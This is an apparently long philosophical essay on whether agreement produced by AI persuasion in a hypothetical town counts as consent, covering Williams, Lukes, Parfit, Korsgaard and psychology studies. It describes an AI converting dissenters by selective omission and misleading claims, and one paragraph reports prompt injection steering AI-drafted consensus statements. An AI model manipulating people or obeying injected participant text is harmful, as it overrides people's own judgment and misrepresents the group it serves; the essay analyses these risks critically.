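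In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, the majority didn't always win. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't move. Separate groups shifted in the same direction on five of the nine questions, which Tessler and colleagues took as a sign that deliberation had helped people reach shared views. But Condorcet's theorem assumes independent judgments, and all the groups had used the same machine, so a bias in it could have moved them the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned more to one side, and found no statistically detectable link. This result counts against a large bias, but the test could have missed a small one.

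### Objections and later results

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions together. It adds that participants should be able to trace and contest how the system has represented them, not just endorse a statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers what people would think of most drafts instead of asking them. A blog post at Communications of the ACM says AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation, but participants who never meet can't form any.

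Tessler and colleagues had already replied to part of this. A statement can record a disagreement, and people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. The town's AI could write that everyone wants fewer fights, but that 30 people think closing the bars is the wrong way to reduce them. Whether it does depends on its instructions, since the same system could just as well look for the wording that best hides the dispute.

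Other systems may not give minority views as much weight as the machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models as summarisers, using 3,000 opinions on ten questions, and found that they systematically under-represented minority views. Larger groups could make this worse. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages. If 30% of residents shared a minority view and were seated at random, they would be a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. A system that passed on only each table's majority view would lose most of the minority's support at the first stage, so it would have to pass on minority views at every stage.

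AI facilitation doesn't always increase agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities, some with an AI facilitator. The facilitator didn't measurably increase consensus, which was already high, but participants liked having it. Its summaries of everyone's suggestions often repeated an unusual proposal, which then became a reference point for the group. AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

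Participants can also steer the draft. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, found that one participant's text can shift an AI-drafted consensus, most easily when opinion is evenly divided, although defences reduce the risk. Ordinary exaggeration might work too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues assume that people describe their views sincerely, and warn that repeat users may learn how to influence the system. For example, a dissenter who would accept bars closing at eleven might write that she could never accept a closing time before two in the morning.

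## Can agreement that the system itself produced count as consent?

Once the AI has converted 25 of the 30 dissenters, 95 of the town's 100 residents want policy A, and the AI's operators can cite this as the town's consent. A remaining dissenter could object that the operators are citing their own work, because the AI made those 25 people want A. Both sides have their facts right, since the 25 sincerely want A and want it because of the AI. Philosophers were arguing about this sort of agreement long before chatbots existed, mostly about states and churches.

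### Power that vouches for itself

The British philosopher Bernard Williams turned the dissenter's objection into a principle. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) starts from the reason people need politics, which is to stop some of them terrorising the others. A state that keeps order only by frightening its subjects hasn't solved this problem, because they now have to fear the state. To do better, it has to offer everyone it rules a justification of its power, and its ability to make them obey doesn't count as one.

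The obvious sign that a state has met this demand is that people accept what it offers. But a state can also use force to drill people into accepting it. If acceptance were always enough, any tyrant with effective enough propaganda would be legitimate. Williams therefore adds what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it.

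Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets the principle as a ban on circular reasoning. A dissenter might want the bars to close at ten because the AI told her it would be best, and trust the AI because it told her that it governs well. All her reasons come from the AI. A neighbour who checked the AI's claims about street fights against the hospital's own records has a reason that doesn't depend on the AI's word.

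It is less clear whether the principle covers a power that only persuades. The town's AI is coercive in that it will fine any bar that stays open after ten, but its conversations contain no threats. Williams admits that the difficulty is deciding what coercive power has "produced". Aytac notes that Williams stretches coercion to include indoctrination, and adds that indoctrination usually depends on some threat. Compulsory schooling, for example, works because the state can take children away from parents who keep them at home. By that reasoning, the principle covers an AI that residents must talk to before they can get a building permit, but it doesn't obviously cover one that a curious dissenter opens at home and can close whenever she likes.

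But the worry about circular reasons also applies to her. If her only reason for wanting A ends up being the AI's word, her agreement is no better evidence that the AI deserves its power than a captive's agreement would be.

Aytac also thinks the principle excludes too much. His example draws on research in social psychology, which finds that people favour their own group even when the grouping is trivial. Some of the 70 might accept the AI's authority mainly because it enforces rules against the 30, and they enjoy being on the winning side. The principle disqualifies their acceptance because the AI's power produced it. But the AI hasn't coerced these people. They are biased, which Aytac argues is different from being dominated, so he would revise the principle to exclude only acceptance that comes from domination. Since some of the original 70 may be biased in this way, their agreement may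 need checking too.

### Wanting what you can get

Williams was writing about justification, but other theorists have asked whether shaping what people want is itself a way of ruling them. *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013), from Social Theory Applied, describes how Robert Dahl, and later Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, studied power through people's behaviour. Dahl looked at who gets their way in an open dispute, and Bachrach and Baratz added the power to keep an issue from coming up. In *Power* (second edition 2005, first published 1974), Lukes adds a third dimension, which he calls the "supreme exercise of power". This is the power to shape people's thoughts and desires so that they have no grievance to raise.

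An AI that outvotes the 30 dissenters uses the kind of power Dahl studied, and one that keeps option B off the ballot uses the kind Bachrach and Baratz described. An AI that converts the dissenters uses what Lukes called the third dimension of power, which is shaping what people believe and want.

This kind of power is hard to detect because a population with no grievances may simply be content. To claim that contented people are under somebody's power, Lukes has to say that their real interests differ from what they want, and critics can reasonably ask who decides what those interests are. The town's case is easier because the 30 said they wanted B before the AI spoke to them. This shows that their views changed, though it doesn't prove B was good for them. If the AI had talked to them since childhood, they might never have wanted B, and there would be no record of an earlier preference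 to compare.

People also adjust their wants without anyone persuading them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to the available options. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster meant an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

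Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, raises two objections to the idea that society should simply satisfy people's preferences. First, if preferences adapt without limit, every policy will satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them can't help society choose between policies. Second, the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would still have been better off with them. The AI's score for final preferences has the same defect, since it counts 25 more people as satisfied although they got nothing they had asked for. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue against a similar defence of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. The defence is that these systems make people better off by satisfying their preferences.

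Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury and comes to prefer it has adapted to what she can do, but it would be strange to tell her that she doesn't really like swimming.

Some of the 30 would probably adapt to A even if the AI said nothing. A year after the bars start closing at ten, a man who used to drink until one might say that late nights were never much fun. He resembles the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. But nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach or talked to him about how they tasted, while the town's AI both takes away the late nights and discusses with residents how enjoyable they were.

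### Ann and Beth

Perhaps the converts' wish for A is their own if they approve of having it. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) summarises the most influential theory of this type, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He holds that a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it and wants it to guide what she does, and has no deeper objection to wanting this. By this test, a smoker's craving is not his own if he wishes he didn't have it, but the 25 converts' desire for A is theirs because they have no wish to stop wanting it.

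Alfred Mele devised a case to show why passing this test isn't enough. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it, a life she came to value over many years. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought just as carefully and decided that other things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he has psychologists study Ann's values and hires brainwashers to secretly implant them in Beth and remove the values that compete with them. Beth now works twelve hours a day too, loves it, and completely approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

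Frankfurt's test can't distinguish Ann from Beth, because it depends only on their present attitudes. Most people feel that Ann governs her own life and that the dean has taken over Beth's. If they are right, whether a person governs her own life depends partly on how she came to want what she wants.

John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes its three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Beth fails the test because she would have resisted the dean's brainwashers if she had known about them.

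The second condition could catch some of the AI's methods, such as making claims faster than a listener can think about them. But gradual persuasion makes the first condition hard to apply. A dissenter's support for A might start at 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI raises it by five points a week, and she doesn't object to any of these steps. After eight weeks she is at 60 and votes for A, although she would have refused if somebody had shown her the whole path on the first day. The test gives no clear answer unless we decide whether to apply it to her views on the first day or her views at each step.

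Another approach is to tell people how they came to their view and see whether they keep it. Williams proposed such a test in an earlier book. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, explains that Williams needed one because a regime can be so good at getting assent that the assent is evidence only of the regime's power. Many ordinary beliefs would survive the test. Someone who learned arithmetic only because the law made her go to school won't give it up when she remembers this, since she can count for herself.

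Unfortunately, Beth might pass it too. If somebody tells her about the dean, she will judge what he did by the values he gave her, and may conclude that he did her a favour. Christman's later view raises a similar problem. *Autonomous by Default* (Quante, 2013) reports that Christman came to think a person need not identify with a desire, provided that she isn't alienated from it, and criticises the change. In the town, this standard would be easier to meet, since a convert who was merely indifferent to what the AI had done might pass.

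Disclosure can still reveal a lot. The correction that worked so well in Costello's first experiment included both a disclosure that the AI had misled people and a rebuttal of its false claims. Its success therefore doesn't show what disclosure does alone, but it suggests that a useful disclosure has to be specific. Telling people "An AI talked to you about the bars" would change few minds, but listing the facts it had selectively left out might change several.

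A more practical question is whether the person had a real alternative. Giving the fox a ladder could test whether it still wants the grapes, and a binding vote with B as an option could test the town's converts. Someone who calls late nights dull only because they are no longer available may vote to have them back. People should also be able to decline the conversation, which may not be possible for a resident who needs a building permit.

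Finally, people can agree beforehand to let someone try to change them. They ask friends to talk them out of smoking, and they pay therapists to help them stop wanting things. The advantage of prior agreement over the other tests is that the person gives it before the AI has changed her. But it covers only what she agreed to, and someone who asks to hear the best case for A hasn't agreed to nine evenings of it. The AI might also have talked her into asking, in which case her earlier agreement needs the same scrutiny as her later one. To avoid this, someone with nothing to gain from her answer should ask for her agreement.

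### Being glad afterwards

Asking the converts whether they are glad they changed their minds can't show whether the AI used excellent arguments or disgraceful ones. The operators may suggest this test, called retrospective endorsement, and some proposals for governing AI's influence treat it as a safeguard. But nearly all of the 25, and Beth as well, would say yes either way, because coming to want A is what made them converts.

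Asking about the method is slightly more informative. A resident may want A and still resent how the AI persuaded her, and that resentment is a useful warning. A lack of resentment is weaker evidence, because people often don't notice when an AI has misled them. Costello's participants, for example, didn't notice.

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) explains more generally why later approval can mislead, even when it is reasonable. Harman begins with a harmless case. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realises that she'll be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. This is good reasoning because working is the better choice, which is both why she should do it and why she'll be glad she did.

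A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks this future gladness will be entirely reasonable, but that the girl should still wait, because her life would go much better if she did. The gladness will come from her love for a particular child, whom she doesn't yet love, so it gives her no reason to conceive now.

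Harman's case of joining the army reserves is closer to political conversion. Someone who enjoys challenging authority knows that the army would make him more respectful of it, and that he would then value the change. Harman argues that it would also be bad reasoning to conclude from this that he should join, although she admits that the mistake is less obvious here.

The same reasoning often supports both options, which is one sign that it is flawed. If the girl waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. In the town, an AI that converted 25 people to A would have 25 glad converts, but if it had instead used the same methods to convert 58 of the 70 to B, it would have 58. If gladness justified conversion, the campaign for B would be better justified, whatever the merits of the policies.

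Measuring how glad people are wouldn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely manage. A fifth would make the whole family worse off, so she shouldn't have one. But if she did, she would be more intensely glad of that choice than she ever would be of the prudent one, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does. Similarly, a convert might feel far more strongly about a new faith than a doubter feels about having been left alone.

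A simpler rule is that nobody can justify an act by a preference that exists only because of the act. This is close to Williams's principle, which concerns power rather than acts. Harman doubts that the rule covers every case, since a person might later have a misleading preference whatever they do now. She thinks future gladness is a reason to believe that one should act, unless something defeats that reason. It can be defeated, for example, if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

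A convert may therefore have good evidence for A if she is glad because there are fewer fights outside her house, but not if she is glad because she can no longer imagine being someone who drank until one in the morning. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses a related difficulty for women who ask mothers whether to have children, since the mothers may be reporting that they are glad their own children exist. A dissenter who wants to learn from earlier converts should ask about specific effects, such as how well they have been sleeping, rather than whether they are glad they changed their minds.

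### Everybody's preferences come from somewhere

A defender of the AI can grant all of this and ask why the 30 like B. Perhaps their parents ran bars, while the parents of the 70 belonged to a temperance society. Nobody chooses their first values, because they would need values to choose by. Ann's love of work may have come from a father who praised her only when she had finished her homework. If outside influence makes a preference worthless, then the votes of the 70 and the objections of the 30 are both worthless, and nobody can consent to anything, including a rule that the AI keep quiet.

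The best argument on the AI's side is that parents and schools shape people's preferences too, so a preference can't be rejected merely because something shaped it. But this doesn't show that all shaping is alike. Every belief has a cause too, and people still trust a belief that came from reading a thermometer more than one that came from a hypnotist. Critics need to explain what makes the AI's influence worse than a parent's or a school's, and they have several possible answers.

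The most obvious reason to doubt this consent is that the AI intended to change people, but parents and teachers intend that too. A better question is what the shaper is trying to produce. A teacher who shows children how to read a flood map doesn't know which policies they will use it to support, whereas an AI assigned to convert them to policy A does. However, a system trained only to keep satisfaction high might produce converts without any recognisable intention, and the converts would be no better off for that.

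The shaper's stake in the result is easier to establish. A stake matters because it gives the AI a reason to recommend A even if A were a bad policy, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that A is good. Williams thought that people have no reason to go on accepting a moral claim if they learn that they accept it only because of someone's power over them, and that their acceptance serves that person's interest. The town's AI has a stake if its score rises with each convert. Its designers could remove that stake by judging the results by the preferences people held at the start.

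A persuader with a stake in the outcome is more dangerous when it has a monopoly. Children hear different things from their parents, teachers and friends, but the town's dissenters may get their news, permits and arguments about the bars from a single system, and have no one else to ask.

A right to have one's old views restored does little to protect a successful convert, because she is glad of the change and won't ask to reverse it. A fixed waiting period would protect her better, because it applies whether or not she wants it. If the 25 conversions faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg's experiments, about four would be left after five to ten months.

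Parents do badly by these standards. They intend to shape their children, care a great deal about the result, and have a near-monopoly on influence for several years, and nobody can fully undo their work. They are excused because a small child has to get values from someone, whereas the 30 are adults who already have some. Parental authority also ends. A mother may be pleased that her grown-up son shares her politics, but she can't cite his agreement as permission to keep making his decisions for him. The AI's operators want to use the agreement of the 25 in much the same way.

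### Counting the 25 again

The 25 probably didn't all change their minds in the same way. In one hypothetical breakdown, nine compared the AI's figures on street fights with the hospital's records. Seven gave in after repeated lectures while applying for permits. Five heard that the closing time was already settled and decided they had never liked late nights. The last four had asked an independent town clerk to arrange a single session in which the AI would make its best case.

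| Converts | Glad afterwards? | Acceptable process? | Would keep the view on learning its cause? | Real alternative? | Agreed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine who checked the figures | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Seven who gave in during permit applications | Yes | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Five who heard that A was settled | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No |
| Four who asked for the session | Yes | Yes, if the AI argued honestly | Probably | Yes | Yes |

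Gladness is the only test that all 25 pass, so it doesn't distinguish among them. The choice of test would matter if the town's charter required 80% support to close the bars permanently. The proposal passes if all 95 supporters count. If only the nine who checked the figures count alongside the original 70, support is 79 and the proposal fails. Adding the four who asked for the session brings support to 83, and it passes.

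Election officials should not strike out the ballots of the seven. Doing so would tell competent adults that they don't know their own minds, and the only record of who belongs in which row may be the AI's. The tests are better suited to judging what the operators may claim. Applying them could mean that the operators must either rely on a vote taken before the campaign or stop the campaign for several months before holding one. With only four lasting converts, A would get 74 votes in the later vote, short of the 80 it needed.

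An ordinary policy may not need the agreement of any of the 25. If a simple majority is enough, A had already won with 70 votes before the AI spoke to anyone. Williams points out that a side can lose a political decision without being declared wrong. The 30 would have to go home at ten, but they could still think the rule was stupid. Williams adds that treating people as opponents can, oddly, show them more respect than treating them only as people to argue with.

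## Does a person survive the loss of their deepest values?

A dissenter who comes to support closing the bars at ten has changed an opinion, and nobody would say that the AI had destroyed her. That description is more plausible when the AI changes the values a person lives by. Suppose policy A would bring a weapons factory to the town, and one of the 30 who oppose it is Clara, a Quaker and lifelong pacifist. She once went to prison for withholding the share of her taxes that paid for the army, and she met most of her friends on marches. After many conversations with the AI, she takes a job at the factory, enjoys it, and thinks she should have outgrown pacifism years ago. No experiment has changed anyone that much, though some have shifted people's moral leanings for at least two weeks.

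Whether Clara has survived is two questions. One is whether the woman at the factory is numerically the same person as the pacifist, that is, whether they are one person rather than two. This is different from being alike. Identical twins are alike but are two people, and a baby grows into a very different pensioner while remaining the same person.

The other question is whether what mattered in the pacifist still exists. Bernard Williams (1973) separated the two questions in *Problems of the Self* when he discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who has taken an elixir, has been 42 for 300 years and is bored with everything. He thought an endless life would be worth wanting for someone only if they would clearly be the one living it, and if it suited the aims that make them want to go on living at all. Clara's life at the factory could meet the first condition but not the second.

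### Nobody has died

Williams thought that personal identity was bodily identity, as Cogito's *Interview with Bernard Williams* (2015) records. The philosopher Eric Olson defends a biological version, on which each of us is a human animal and exists as long as that animal stays alive. Clara's body stayed alive throughout her conversations with the AI, so on either view she survived them.

One of Williams's arguments that personal identity depends on the body appeals to fear, and it can be adapted to this case. Suppose Clara learns that the AI will convert her tonight, and that the woman who wakes up in her bed tomorrow will have an operation without anaesthetic. She will dread the conversion, but she will probably dread the operation too, which would be odd if she expected not to survive the conversion.

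Williams admitted that a different story supports the opposite conclusion. If two people seem to exchange minds, it is natural to think that each has moved into the other's body. But Clara's case involves no such exchange, so the operation is the closer comparison.

### The nobleman's promise

Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compared people to nations. After an event like the Norman Conquest, it may be unclear whether the old nation survived, but once we know what changed and what didn't, there is nothing left to find out. He applied the same view to people and called it the Complex View. On the opposing Simple View, any future person must be either wholly me or someone else.

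On the Complex View, the important links are psychological. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as the link between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out, and it comes in degrees. Continuity needs only an unbroken chain of such links. A man who has forgotten his tenth birthday has no direct memory link to that day, but he has continuity of memory with it if, on every day since, he remembered the day before.

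Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists, and that her husband cannot release her from it on the young man's behalf. Clara could have asked a friend for a similar promise, such as never to give her a reference for a weapons company.

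Parfit claimed only that the Complex View makes this way of thinking more plausible. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, showed that it quickly creates problems. If a promise cannot bind a later self, the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. The wife may also have become a later self over some 20 years, in which case she never promised anything. And if her husband's change of mind amounts to his death, she is his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires. Beck's simplest objection is that a man who stops being a socialist keeps many of his memories, character traits and projects, and that his wife made her promise to all of him.

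Parfit also came to think that identity is not what matters in survival. *Persons in Prospect* quotes him as saying that if a machine destroyed him and made an exact replica, this would be about as good as ordinary survival. If he was right, what matters can continue without the same person, and a person might also survive but lose what matters.

### Counting and weighing

To illustrate Beck's objection, suppose 100 psychological links connect Clara at 50 with Clara at 60, and 20 of them are convictions that follow from her pacifism. The AI removes those 20, leaving 80. In his later *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit set the threshold for strong connectedness at half the links that hold from one day to the next in almost everyone's life. Clara easily meets this threshold, but only because the count gives her refusal to kill the same weight as her recipe for leek soup.

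Williams offers a way of weighing them. People have many desires only on the assumption that they will go on living. Clara wants her dinner, for example, but she doesn't stay alive in order to have it. Other desires, which he calls categorical, give her a reason to go on living. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains that Williams calls a categorical desire a ground project when it is closely tied to someone's existence, gives their life meaning and carries them into the future. According to the paper, such a project may conflict with morality, and it may also be entirely unselfish. Clara's pacifism seems to qualify. But Williams thought that people usually have several ground projects, and that life would lose its meaning only if they lost all or most of them. Clara also has two daughters, and if she still lives largely for them, she has lost a great deal of what gave her life meaning,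 but not all of it.

Christine Korsgaard, in a reply to Parfit, argues that people have practical reasons to see themselves as one agent over time, even if no deep fact makes them so. Clara has only one body, so she can't work at the factory and picket it on the same morning. She also can't carry out a long plan unless she treats the woman who will finish it as herself.

Korsgaard uses the term practical identity for a description under which a person values herself, such as being a mother or a Quaker. These descriptions give people reasons to act, and some make certain acts unthinkable. To violate the most important ones, she writes, is "to no longer be who you are". If the pacifist Clara had said that she couldn't work at the factory, she would have meant that she couldn't do so and still be who she was, since she was physically able to do the work.

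### Is he still Jim?

Psychologists Strohminger and Nichols (2014) put similar questions to Americans in five online experiments, reported in *The essential moral self*. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant. Depending on the version, he wakes up unchanged or loses his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires, or his moral conscience. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 3.7 when he had lost his memories, and 4.8, past the neutral midpoint of 4, when he had lost his conscience.

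The other four experiments gave moral traits the same priority.

| What people imagined | Participants | Moral traits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pill permanently removes one trait | 209 | Person changes by 61% | Memory: 39% |
| Jim's soul enters a new body | 318 | 4.7 out of 7 for moving with the soul | Memory: 4.2 |
| Someone's true self survives reincarnation | 118 | Honesty survives in 89% of choices | Intelligence: 38% |
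| An old friend reappears after 40 years | 79 | True self changes by 62% | Memory: about 36% |

These results seem to favour weighing over counting, but they don't fit Clara very well. Jim loses all capacity for moral concern, whereas Clara still has a conscience and has changed her mind about what it requires. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people saw less change in identity when someone changed their view on a controversial moral question than when someone lost a moral belief nearly everyone shares, such as one about murder. Dissenters mostly disagree with the majority about controversial questions.

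It is also doubtful that these experiments measure numerical identity. People say that a friend is "a different person" since his divorce and still expect him to return what he borrowed before it. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* describes Starmans and Bloom's objection that this research confuses being the same person with being similar. *One—But Not the Same* repeated two of the best-known experiments, but looked at how participants used names and pronouns instead of asking them to settle a philosophical dispute. It found no evidence that moral change affected whether people thought they were reading about one man or two. So the results are some evidence of what people value in each other, which bears on the second question about Clara, but they don't suggest that the public thinks she has died.

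### Changes for the better

The railway worker Phineas Gage survived an iron rod through the skull in 1848, and friends reportedly found him so altered that he was "no longer Gage". In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) asked whether people would say the same if the accident had made him nicer. He gave 140 participants one of two stories, in which a kind Phineas becomes cruel or a cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants then rated which of two characters' views they agreed with, on a scale from 1 (the same man has changed) to 7 (the original man no longer exists). The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better.

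Tobia did the same with Parfit's nobleman and another 140 people. The average was 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for a reversed one, in which a young man who wants to keep the land later wants to give it away. People were more inclined to think that the wife should still keep her promise when her husband had become less generous.

All four averages are below the midpoint, so even the nobleman who lost his ideals seemed to most people more like one man than two. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports Prinz and Nichols's finding that moral change, including improvement, disrupted perceived identity more than memory loss did. In Strohminger and Nichols's pill experiment, curing someone of psychopathy seemed to change them by 74%, compared with 64% for removing their empathy. In *Gauging Personal Identity*, Tobia points out that the older nobleman's wife still seems to be his wife, and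 that Gage would still owe the same taxes.

If direction affects these judgements, it matters who decides what counts as an improvement. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to see good behaviour as coming from a person's "true self", and that observers' own values influence what they take the true self to be. The political part of their research, with 201 participants, found only a small effect. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated it with 803 Americans and found a much larger one.

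Lee and Feldman's participants read about people who had changed, for instance from atheist to religious or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. They rated from 1 to 9 whether a true self had emerged that had always been there. Conservatives' ratings averaged 6.63 for changes in a conservative direction and 5.57 for changes in a liberal direction. Liberals' ratings averaged 4.89 for the conservative changes and 6.11 for the liberal ones. Some of the "liberal" changes, such as a greedy person becoming generous, would please most conservatives too, which may be why conservatives rated the liberal changes fairly high.

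In another part of the study, participants could attribute a change to the true self or to a "surface self" made up of things learned from society. When someone turned away from terrorism, 77% chose the true self, compared with 46% when someone turned towards it.

The 70 who want the factory are therefore badly placed to judge what happened to Clara. They will tend to think that her family and her Quaker meeting had imposed pacifism on the real Clara, and that the AI helped free her from it. They could sincerely believe this whatever methods the AI had used. Lee and Feldman also found a weak tendency to see more of the true self in changes that fitted social norms, and a majority's view is often the norm. Clara's old friends have the opposite bias and might call any conversion a loss, even one she had reasoned out alone.

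Neither side can become neutral just by deciding to, but each can imagine the same process converting someone in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI had held the same conversations with a contented arms engineer until he resigned and joined the Quakers. If the 70 would call that brainwashing, they should say the same about Clara.

### Twenty steps

Perhaps survival depends on how quickly a person changes. If Clara had woken up one morning eager to build missiles, her daughters would have called a doctor. Instead, the AI takes her through 20 steps, each replacing one conviction. At the first step, she agrees that a nurse may hold down a violent patient. At the fifth, she accepts that police may shoot a murderer to stop him, and at the eleventh, that a country may resist an invasion. By the fifteenth, she thinks the country needs factories to do so, and at the twentieth, she applies for a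 job building missiles. She sleeps on every step and still sincerely agrees with it in the morning. She would have ended the conversation if the AI had described the twentieth step on the first day.

If Clara is numerically the same person before and after each step, then she is the same person at the end as at the start, because identity is transitive. Anyone who denies this must say which step ended her, and none looks big enough. Parfit's alternative is that survival comes in degrees. Psychological connectedness isn't transitive, so it can weaken over many small steps. Clara just before any step and Clara just after it share 99 of the 100 links, but the first and last Clara share only 80, and none of the 20 convictions. Gradual change therefore can't guarantee that what mattered has survived.

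Nor does sudden change show that it hasn't. Clara might give up pacifism in an afternoon after watching soldiers stop a massacre.

The first Clara would have refused the values she ended up with, but that alone does not make the conversion wrong. By that standard, most growing up would be wrong too, since few ten-year-olds would agree to become the adults they turn into. People also make Clara's change on their own. A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, published a pacifist book in 1934 and a defence of fighting Germany in 1940. Few people would say that this change destroyed him, because he was responding to Hitler.

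Korsgaard's reply to Parfit suggests a better distinction. She argues that a person can change greatly and keep what matters in her identity if she makes the changes herself, but not if outside forces simply produce them. Milne could have stopped anywhere, and nobody had chosen his destination. Clara answered 20 small questions, and the AI used her answers to settle a large one it never asked. If the AI told her at the start that its aim was for her to work at the factory, and she could go back a step as easily as forward, any change she went on to make would be much more her own.

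### Changes people go looking for

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that a preview would tell Clara enough. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they most care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. Someone deciding whether to accept can't imagine what it would be like, and can't rely on her present tastes, because becoming a vampire would change them. Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child. She thinks the rational way to make such a choice is to decide whether you want to discover who you would become.

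This weakens the authority of the first Clara, whose horror at the factory may be as poorly informed as a human's horror at drinking blood, but it doesn't strengthen the AI's position much. Approval afterwards can't justify a conversion, and Paul's answer concerns someone who faces a choice. The first Clara could say that she isn't curious about the later Clara and would rather not become her.

Some people want to acquire values they don't yet have. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class although classical music bores her. She can't cite the pleasure of listening as her reason, because she doesn't feel it yet, and if she only wanted a good mark, she wouldn't be trying to value the music. She has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one she knows she grasps imperfectly and expects to understand once she has changed. Callard thinks an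 aspirant is partly responsible for the person she becomes, even though teachers help her a great deal.

Clara could have aspired too, if she had begun to suspect that her pacifism was partly a fear of conflict and had asked the AI to help her become someone who could defend others. The AI might then have used many of the same arguments, but she would have been trying out the new outlook for herself and could have noticed when it went wrong. She might have stopped at the eleventh step, believing in national defence but still wanting nothing to do with an arms factory. An AI helping her to aspire would have to treat that as a success.

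### What "destroyed" would have to mean

Taken literally, the claim that the AI destroyed Clara is false on the bodily and biological views. On Parfit's view it is at most partly true, because so many other psychological links remain. It is more defensible as a claim about what she lived for, but only if her pacifism organized most of her life and the AI brought about the change without her taking much part in it.

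It also matters whether any of the old commitment survives in the new one. If Clara builds air defences because she can't bear to think of children under bombardment, much of the pacifist in her remains. Much less remains if she no longer minds who buys the missiles. An observer who knew only that she had switched from B to A couldn't tell which of these had happened.

The word is far too strong for most conversions. It doesn't fit people who accept a new closing time, and it probably doesn't fit most of those who changed sides on a public policy after 14 minutes with a chatbot. Even in Clara's case, critics of the AI have a reason not to claim that the pacifist literally ceased to exist. If she did, the woman at the factory is a different person, who can't complain about what the AI did, claim compensation for it or go back to Clara's old meeting. But she might do all three in a few years,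 and if she did, her friends at the meeting would say that Clara had come back.

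## Would persuasion be fair if dissenters had equally good AI advocates?

Clara argued alone against an AI whose aim was to get her into the factory. Suppose an equally capable AI had helped her by making the best case for pacifism and pointing out the other AI's tricks. If she had still taken the job, her conversion would be easier to defend. This suggests that converting the town's 30 dissenters is legitimate only if they could have called on advocacy as strong as the majority's. Converting them against an equally good opponent might also be some evidence that A is the better policy, while converting them unopposed is not.

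### Believers and barristers

John Stuart Mill gave one argument for this condition in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people who know only their own side of a case don't know even that side well, and that they need to hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest", not just from their own teachers, who add a refutation.

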